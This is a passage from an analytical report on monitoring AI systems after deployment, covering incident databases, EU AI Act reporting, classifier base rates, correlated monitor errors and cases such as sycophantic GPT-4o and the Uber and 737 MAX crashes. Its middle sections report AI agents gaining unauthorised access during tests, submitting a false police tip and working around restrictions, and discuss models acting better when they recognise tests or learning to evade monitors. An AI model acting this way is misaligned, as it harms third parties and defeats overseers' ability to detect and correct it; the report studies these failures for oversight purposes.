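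That statement is weaker than it sounds, because it is another count without a rate. If the incidents came from a single school year, with 13 weeks of classes before 17 November and 24 after, 65% of them would fall after the fix at an unchanged weekly rate. Even if the software had cut the rate by 45%, a slight majority would still fall after it. A growing fleet would push the share up further. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. The later incidents do show that the fix did not eliminate the problem.

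Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The company says it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But a citation requires a witness or a camera and an official who decides to issue it, and schools close for the summer. A more useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on too early, before and after the update. Waymo is best placed to calculate this from its vehicles' recordings, and NHTSA could check a sample against footage from the buses.

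The case also shows that surveillance can be slow even when there is video evidence. Nearly a year passed between the end of the software update and the formal review of whether it had worked.

### Public databases of AI incidents

No agency collects reports on AI in general as the FDA does for drugs, but volunteers and international bodies have built public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group articles about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

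Both depend heavily on journalists, so an incident has to be newsworthy as well as harmful. A driverless car blocking an ambulance will probably be recorded, but a delay in treatment caused by a patient's low score will not be, unless her family finds out about the software and talks to a reporter. Well-known companies and countries with a large English-language press are likely to be over-represented. As with drug reports, a rise in entries could reflect more harm, more use or more interest from editors.

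The databases are still useful for showing that a type of failure has happened at least once. A hospital about to buy a model can look up how similar models have failed and test for those failures.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments link incidents to data on where companies have integrated AI models and how much people use them. This data would supply the missing number of uses. Governments would probably need a law to obtain it, because many companies treat these figures as trade secrets.

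### Monitoring and reporting duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general reporting law. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

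artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is important because a provider can overwrite software in minutes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

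The timetable is confusing because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment made in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the starting date of Articles 72 and 73.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
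| 2 December 2027 | Main rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, however old they are |

Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists both articles as in force since August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the amended act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the main rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole act, so it would release almost every system now in use from the reporting duty. A provider could keep selling the same design for years without reporting under Article 73. The Commission or a court may interpret the exemption more narrowly, but until then providers can argue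 that they don't have to report.

The system for receiving reports is also unfinished. The Commission was due to give providers guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September, in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), but the final version had still not appeared in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Several member states had not yet appointed the authorities to supervise some of the systems. Reports on certain systems, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, go to the EU's AI Office instead.

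For the deterioration model, Article 73 would add little even in full force. If the model counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already cover injuries and deaths. Under either law, someone must first suspect that the software played a part. The monitoring plan therefore matters more to the hospital's patients than the ten-day deadline. A provider will find the fault with beta blockers if it regularly compares the model's misses across drug groups, but may never learn of it if it waits for reports.

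## Watching general-purpose models and agents in use

A drug regulator usually learns of a harm only after someone reports it or a patient sees a doctor. The company that runs a chatbot often has a record of every conversation, so it could in principle look for harm itself. But it has far more records than people can read, and many of them have no simple test of whether the system did well.

### Why chatbots and agents are harder to monitor

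The hospital's deterioration model does one job, and a doctor can later judge whether each score was right. If the hospital also gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot, they might use it in one morning to check a drug dose, summarise a patient's notes and draft a letter to a grieving family. The dose question has a correct answer, but two good letters can differ in every sentence, and two doctors may disagree about which is better.

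A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. If it recommends a dangerous dose once in 50 answers on average, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss the fault. She would have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Conversations are often private, so the provider can't let its staff browse them freely. Providers also replace their models every few months. The hospital needed 69 days to detect a moderate fall in its model's sensitivity, and a chatbot might have a new version before such a test was finished.

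An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its mistakes can include actions such as deleting a file or submitting a form, and they can affect people who have never used the system and don't know that an AI was involved.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, has made the broadest survey of these problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. It sorts what people monitor into six categories, shown here with examples for the hospital's chatbot.

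| Category | What the hospital might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are its summaries still accurate after an update? |
| Operations | Does it answer promptly on a busy night? |
| Human factors | Do nurses still check the doses it gives? |
| Security | Has anyone tricked it into releasing records? |
| Compliance | Do staff enter data that privacy law protects? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are doctors across the country losing a skill? |

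Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. They also disagreed about who should do the monitoring. A developer may not know what its model is used for unless the deployer tells it, and the deployer can't see how the model works. The hospital could spot a wrong dose but not know whether the model, its instructions or the software that fetched the patient's notes had caused it.

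One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This may be the most serious gap, since a hospital that notices its chatbot giving strange answers on a Friday night needs to know who can switch it off. Others said companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that no one would build monitoring until customers wanted it.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people and AI systems affect each other. The difference could also reflect who attended the workshops. The survey collects opinions and does not test any monitoring method, and its literature search ended in June 2025, before the agent incidents described below.

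### The base-rate problem

The usual way to search a large number of conversations is with a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories such as harmful and harmless. It flags the suspicious ones, and people review them.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the result is:

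| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, or 0.9%. In general, if a proportion *p* of conversations is harmful, and the classifier flags a proportion *s* of those and *f* of the others:

share of flags that are real = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of flagged conversations that are actually harmful to only 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 8%, so a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms.

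A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a million flags a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 6,300 people working eight hours a day. One flag in 112 would be a real case, so reviewers would probably become less attentive, as doctors do with prescribing alerts.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of harm. If the share of harmful conversations doubled to 2 in 10,000, the classifier would flag 10,178 conversations per million instead of 10,089, a rise of less than 1% that would be easy to overlook. The company would do better to review a random sample of the flags and track how many are correct.

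A second classifier can reduce the work. If it also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, it will pass on 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining flags are real. But the two classifiers together miss 19 of the 100 harmful conversations, while the first alone missed 10. The calculation assumes that the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If both wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, as is likely when they were trained on the same examples, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

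A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic, and some faults are much rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Monitoring by the company found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs (1 in 10,000) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% (1 in 500,000). At that second rate, about one in 5,600 of the example classifier's flags would be real. The true rates may be higher, because these figures leave out any cases the monitoring missed.

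A classifier can also find only the kinds of harm that someone has specified. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Studying use without reading conversations

A provider can use software to look for problems that nobody has described. The software groups similar conversations and writes a short description of each group, which staff read instead of the conversations. Anthropic's tool for this is called Clio. If the group "questions about stopping medication" suddenly grew, the provider could test how its model answers those questions.

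Rao and colleagues report limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. Clio can't determine for certain why someone made a request, so a novelist and a poisoner who ask about the same toxin may look identical. Showing more detail also reduces privacy, but if Clio shows only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, a new problem that affects 200 people may stay hidden.

Providers can also turn real conversations into tests. They take a random sample, remove personal details, give the same requests to a new version of the model and compare its answers with the old ones. These requests reflect what people ask far better than questions engineers invent. But long conversations are hard to test this way, because the user's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer. To test an agent, the provider also has to rebuild the websites and files the agent was working with.

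Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research on a public collection of chatbot conversations, where software for detecting personal information missed most of the sensitive content in sexual stories. A company that builds tests from such material needs users' permission or a very careful filter.

### An update that did well in tests

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

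OpenAI's standard tests of the update had given good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

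The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test measured success by the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would score well whether or not it was good for them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

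Three days is fast, probably because the change was obvious and reached many people at once. A subtler fault, or one that affected only people in a mental-health crisis, could have lasted much longer. The users most harmed by sycophancy may also be the least likely to complain, because the chatbot is telling them they are right.

### Faults that come and go

Later that year, Anthropic took weeks to find out why its Claude models had got worse. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share sent to the wrong servers, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

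Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. The fix took longer to reach some third-party platforms that offer Claude.

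A calculation using invented test scores and the real shares of misrouted requests shows why ordinary tests could miss the first bug. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when they go to the wrong servers.

| Share of requests misrouted | Average score | Test questions needed to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.84% | about 390,000 |
| 16% | 76.8% | about 1,000 |

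The last column uses the same standards as the hospital's test, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. A small average decline can still be severe for a few people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing.

Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Users who report a bad answer therefore give the company evidence it might not otherwise be able to examine.

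The company has developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Running them on those systems matters as much as making them more sensitive, because a test on a separate copy of the model bypasses the faulty routing and can't detect misrouted requests, however many questions it contains.

### Reading agents' logs

An agent's log records each action, such as the page it opened and the form it filled in. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that such records are of little use until somebody searches them well.

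In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Staff missed another set of transcripts that also involved internet access. They discovered these in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

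Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it doesn't prove that there were only four. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four known cases about one time in 16 (0.5^4). The four also came from tests by the same partner, so they may be easier to find than other kinds of incidents. The reviewer was itself a Claude model and might overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing.

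Anthropic also looked for less serious behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around a fee or other restriction to obtain data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

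In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first heard of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

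Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the October cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, where the worst incidents had happened, and only later reached ordinary tasks. This order was sensible, but it delayed the review of a case involving a form on a police website. Rijo adds that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents occur.

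The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Fault | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
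| Sycophantic GPT-4o | User feedback and other signals after release | 3 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | User complaints | About 3 weeks until an investigation, 30 days until a fix |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own review | 81 days until the police knew |
| Unauthorised access in January 2026 | Preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator | About 7 months |

The two faults that users could see were found sooner. People affected by the agents' actions had little chance to recognise that an agent was responsible, since a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this explanation is plausible, and it suggests that developers can't rely on complaints to learn what agents do. The agсases also happened in tests and internal use, where the developer has the logs. When a customer runs the agent, the provider and the deployer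 may each hold only part of the record.

### Stopping an action before it happens

Reviewing logs can't take back a form that an agent has already submitted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action even if nobody is watching. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

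False alarms do more harm here, though, because each one stops legitimate work. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt 87% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99^200). To interrupt no more than 1% of these tasks, it could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 20,000. A developer under pressure to make its agent useful may respond by making the classifier less sensitive.

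Specifying which actions are harmful is also hard. Users usually want a form to be submitted, but the Philadelphia form was a problem because its contents were invented and it went to murder investigators. A rule against escaping from a test would probably not have covered that submission.

Anthropic says that newer monitoring software blocks every case it described in October, according to Rijo. This shows that the software can handle known cases, but a new kind of mistake would be a harder test. The company has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the software works reliably. This removes the hazard from those evaluations, but customers who want an agent to book flights or fill in forms can't switch off internet access.

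### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it detects a test, much as American hospitals had slightly lower death rates during inspection weeks. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use.

Suppose a model behaves badly in a proportion *b* of real tasks. It recognises a proportion *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will then show:

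measured rate = *b* × (1 − *r*)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 0.2%. A developer who sees the rate fall from 1% to 0.2% after an update can't tell from that alone whether the model has improved or has become better at recognising tests. These figures are close to the worst case, because recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. The share of tests a model recognises is also hard to measure. Its written reasoning may mention that a task looks like a test, but the model may also notice this without writing it down.

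A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for imitations, which might make it more willing to attack them. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reports that when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A false belief about the setting therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the model's actions. However, the experiment can't settle the matter, because the model might have recognised the edited transcript as a test.

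Evaluation awareness makes evidence from real use more valuable. Tests built from real requests should be harder to recognise than invented ones, and logs of ordinary work contain no tests. But a model might behave differently if it has learned that someone monitors its work. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a model could appear cooperative when it expects to be observed and pursue other aims when it thinks detection is unlikely.

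Developers can create a similar problem by accident. If they train a model to avoid whatever a monitor flags, the flags may become rarer because the behaviour has stopped, or because the model has learned to do it in ways the monitor misses. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people try to control it. One safeguard is to keep a second monitor out of training and compare its results with the first's. If the first monitor's flags fall by 80% while the second's stay the same, the developers have reason to doubt that the model has improved.

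## How the four measures depend on one another

A company can audit a system, train its operators, post warnings and evaluate its behaviour, and still leave a known fault in place for months. Each measure covers only part of correcting a fault, so fixing it depends on information from one measure reaching the people responsible for the next.

### From a finding to a correction

Someone has to detect that the system is doing worse, diagnose the cause, get a decision from a person with authority to act, correct or withdraw the system, and check that the correction worked. The table shows how long each step takes for the hospital's deterioration model after its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, with one true case a day. The first and last durations come from the formula for detecting a decline, and the other three are invented.

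| Step | At the hospital | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The regular count of missed patients triggers an alarm | 69 |
| Diagnosis | Staff compare misses by ward, drug and software version, and find the fault with beta blockers | 14 |
| Authority | A safety committee meets and demands a correction from the provider | 10 |
| Correction | The provider retrains the model and the hospital installs it | 60 |
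| Check | The hospital counts misses again | 83 |

The check takes longer than the detection because the count varies more by chance around 80% than around 90%. If the correction fails, the hospital may not know until day 236.

In the 153 days before the correction arrives, the model misses about 15 more patients than it would have at 90%. If a senior nurse can order temporary hourly examinations for patients on beta blockers as soon as staff know the cause, and these catch 80% of the extra misses from then on, the number of extra missed patients falls to about 10.

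Real cases have stalled at different steps. Anthropic received complaints about its misrouted requests for weeks before it found the cause. Gujarat's regulator had the power to close plants but did not believe the audits. Waymo updated its cars' software nearly a year before NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the update had worked.

### What each measure supplies to the others

Trainers can use ongoing evaluation to decide which failures to train for. If the weekly count shows that most misses involve patients on beta blockers, the nurses' course can use those patients' records as cases. The hospital can also focus its warning on cases involving these patients.

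Operators supply information that the records leave out. A nurse at the bedside may notice that the software is displaying another patient's pulse, an error that comparing scores with outcomes would not explain. Training can teach her what to include in her report.

Audits show whether the other three measures are being carried out. An auditor can re-read a sample of records to check the labels, count how often nurses examine a patient after a warning, and follow ten incident reports to see whether anyone acted on them.

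Because the measures are connected, an omission in one can also spread to the others. If the provider never recorded which drugs its test patients took, its test results won't reveal the fault, so its training course and warning won't cover it. An auditor who takes her criteria from the provider's list of known risks will miss it too.

### The arithmetic of layers

Several imperfect checks can together catch almost all faults, provided they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of faults independently, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

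Suppose instead that half of each check's misses have a shared cause that defeats all three. Then 5% of faults get past every check, however good the checks are at finding the others. If each check misses a proportion *m* of faults, and a proportion *s* defeats all *n* checks through a shared cause, the share that all of them miss is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × [(*m* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)]^*n*

The second term covers faults that the checks miss independently. With *m* at 10%, the results are:

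| Share of each check's misses with a shared cause | Missed by three checks | Missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When half the misses have a shared cause, adding a fourth check barely reduces the missed faults, while halving that proportion (*s*) cuts them to about 2.5%. A company in that position should look for the shared cause before paying for another check.

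The calculation also assumes that someone corrects every fault a check finds. If one overworked committee has to approve every correction, the committee is a shared cause of failure.

### Shared causes in AI

The provider's data are one shared cause, as in the example of the unrecorded drugs. Another arises when a developer uses a language model to monitor a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

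Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself.

A monitor from a different company may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ both miss a fault, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

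*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Two checkers that miss 10% and 5% of faults will together miss 0.5% if their errors are independent. They will together miss 5% if the weaker checker also misses every fault that the better one misses.

The researchers tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, mostly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce shared misses in the example from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the study itself, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the difference was reversed, at 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. A monitor's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than which company made it, although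 a monitor that reads an agent's log may behave differently from one that judges short claims.

Adding more models has limited value too. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that overlap, since some of the "errors" could be reasonable answers.

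A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. It can ask two monitors separately whether a dose is safe and whether the same dose is unsafe. If both monitors say yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But this test can't detect a dangerous dose that both consistently call safe.

Commercial pressure can weaken all four measures at once. A provider in a hurry to sell may choose a lenient auditor, a short operator training course, a vague warning and monitoring that rarely raises an alarm. The provider could still document four separate safeguards, even though the same deadline had weakened all of them.

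### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows weaknesses in all four measures.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the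 crash. Otherwise, Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The Uber operator's training was fairly good by the standards of most workplaces. It lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company knew about jaywalkers well enough to train operators for them, but its software still couldn't anticipate them. Training also couldn't keep the operator attentive through months of uneventful driving, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated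 mode.

Two other protections were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, because their radar could interfere with Uber's equipment. These systems avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations by Volvo, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second operator, who had recorded unusual events. Uber said this let it run more test cars.

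Uber could audit its operators because a camera recorded each of them. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Reviewing a random sample of shifts could have shown whether phone use was common, which can't be determined from the 18 cases alone.

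In the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car, the failures of the safety measures were linked. A system that usually drives well makes its operator complacent, and the car most needed its operator to be alert when the system failed. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

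Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, allow for jaywalkers, and brake even when braking could only make an impact less severe. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The software changes and the automatic braking matter most for preventing a similar crash, because they can work even if the operator is looking at a phone.

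### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The pilots countered the software more than 20 times.

The FAA received an analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November and issued an emergency directive three days later. As a temporary measure while Boeing redesigned the software, the directive told pilots to follow a revised version of an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the moving surface on the tail. The FAA (2020) later explained that it had concluded an average crew could cope because the crew on the flight before the crash had met the same fault and landed safely. But a second crew met the fault the next day and crashed, so one safe landing was weak evidence for that conclusion.

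The directive did not mention MCAS. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA removed the name from a draft because it feared that an unfamiliar term would confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the omission left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. She also said that the listed symptoms did not clearly identify an MCAS failure, and that the directive should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

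In December, FAA staff estimated that if pilots had the directive but Boeing never corrected the software, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's lifetime. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years. They expected a correction by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

A rough calculation shows why that could have seemed tolerable. If the predicted crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, a fleet of 387 (the number in service by March 2019) would have about a 3% chance of a crash in eight months. But the estimate was based on only one pilot in 100 responding wrongly. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 24%.

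FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing noted the test result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

Training and auditing did not compensate. On 30 January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the older 737 learn about MCAS only by reading. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate this but warned Boeing that it might not meet the standard for such minimal training, which requires that forgetting the material would not affect safety. Meanwhile, a draft FAA review had found no breach of the rules in how Boeing certified MCAS. The review tested compliance with the rules, and a design could comply even if it relied on one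 sensor and a quick response from the pilot.

Nine days after the FAA's reply, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after other countries had done so.

The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. Under the new design, the software compares two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and it must leave pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also repaired the warning that appears when the sensors disagree, which was supposed to be standard but had worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

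The FAA and other regulators concluded that pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. Airlines also had to test both sensors on each aircraft before returning it to service. The most important change was a requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots still had better training and a working alert, but the design no longer assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.

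Following a process is weak evidence of safety, even for the regulator. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA followed its risk-assessment process after the crashes, according to HSToday. From 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than the minimum number of audits of Boeing's production, but Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reports that the inspector general still called the audit policy inadequate for a manufacturer so large and complex.

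### Whether to release and monitor, or redesign first

Critics argue that relying on these measures lets companies release systems that should be redesigned or withheld. The 737 MAX is their best evidence. The directive gave regulators a reason to keep the aircraft flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. Uber's reliance on an operator similarly made it easier to test a car that could not predict the path of a jaywalker. The hierarchy of controls also supports the critics, because it ranks design changes above measures that depend on people.

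An FAA safety official, Ali Bahrami, defended the decision to rely on pilots while Boeing worked on the software. "Pilots are part of the system," he told the committee's staff, adding that many other emergencies also depend on them. His point is fair about aviation in general, where crews handle many failures safely, but it is a weaker defence of the directive, which did not name the software that pilots might have to overcome or explain how it worked.

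The better argument for measures after release is that some failures appear only in use. Drug trials are usually too small to reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and about a third of the new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 had a safety event afterwards. Other faults do not exist before release. Anthropic's misrouting of requests arose in the servers that handled customers' traffic, so no earlier test of the model could have found it.

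Withholding a system can also lead to deaths. If the hospital switched off its deterioration model because of the fault affecting patients on beta blockers, it would lose the alerts for everyone else. It could instead stop relying on the score for those patients and examine them at fixed times.

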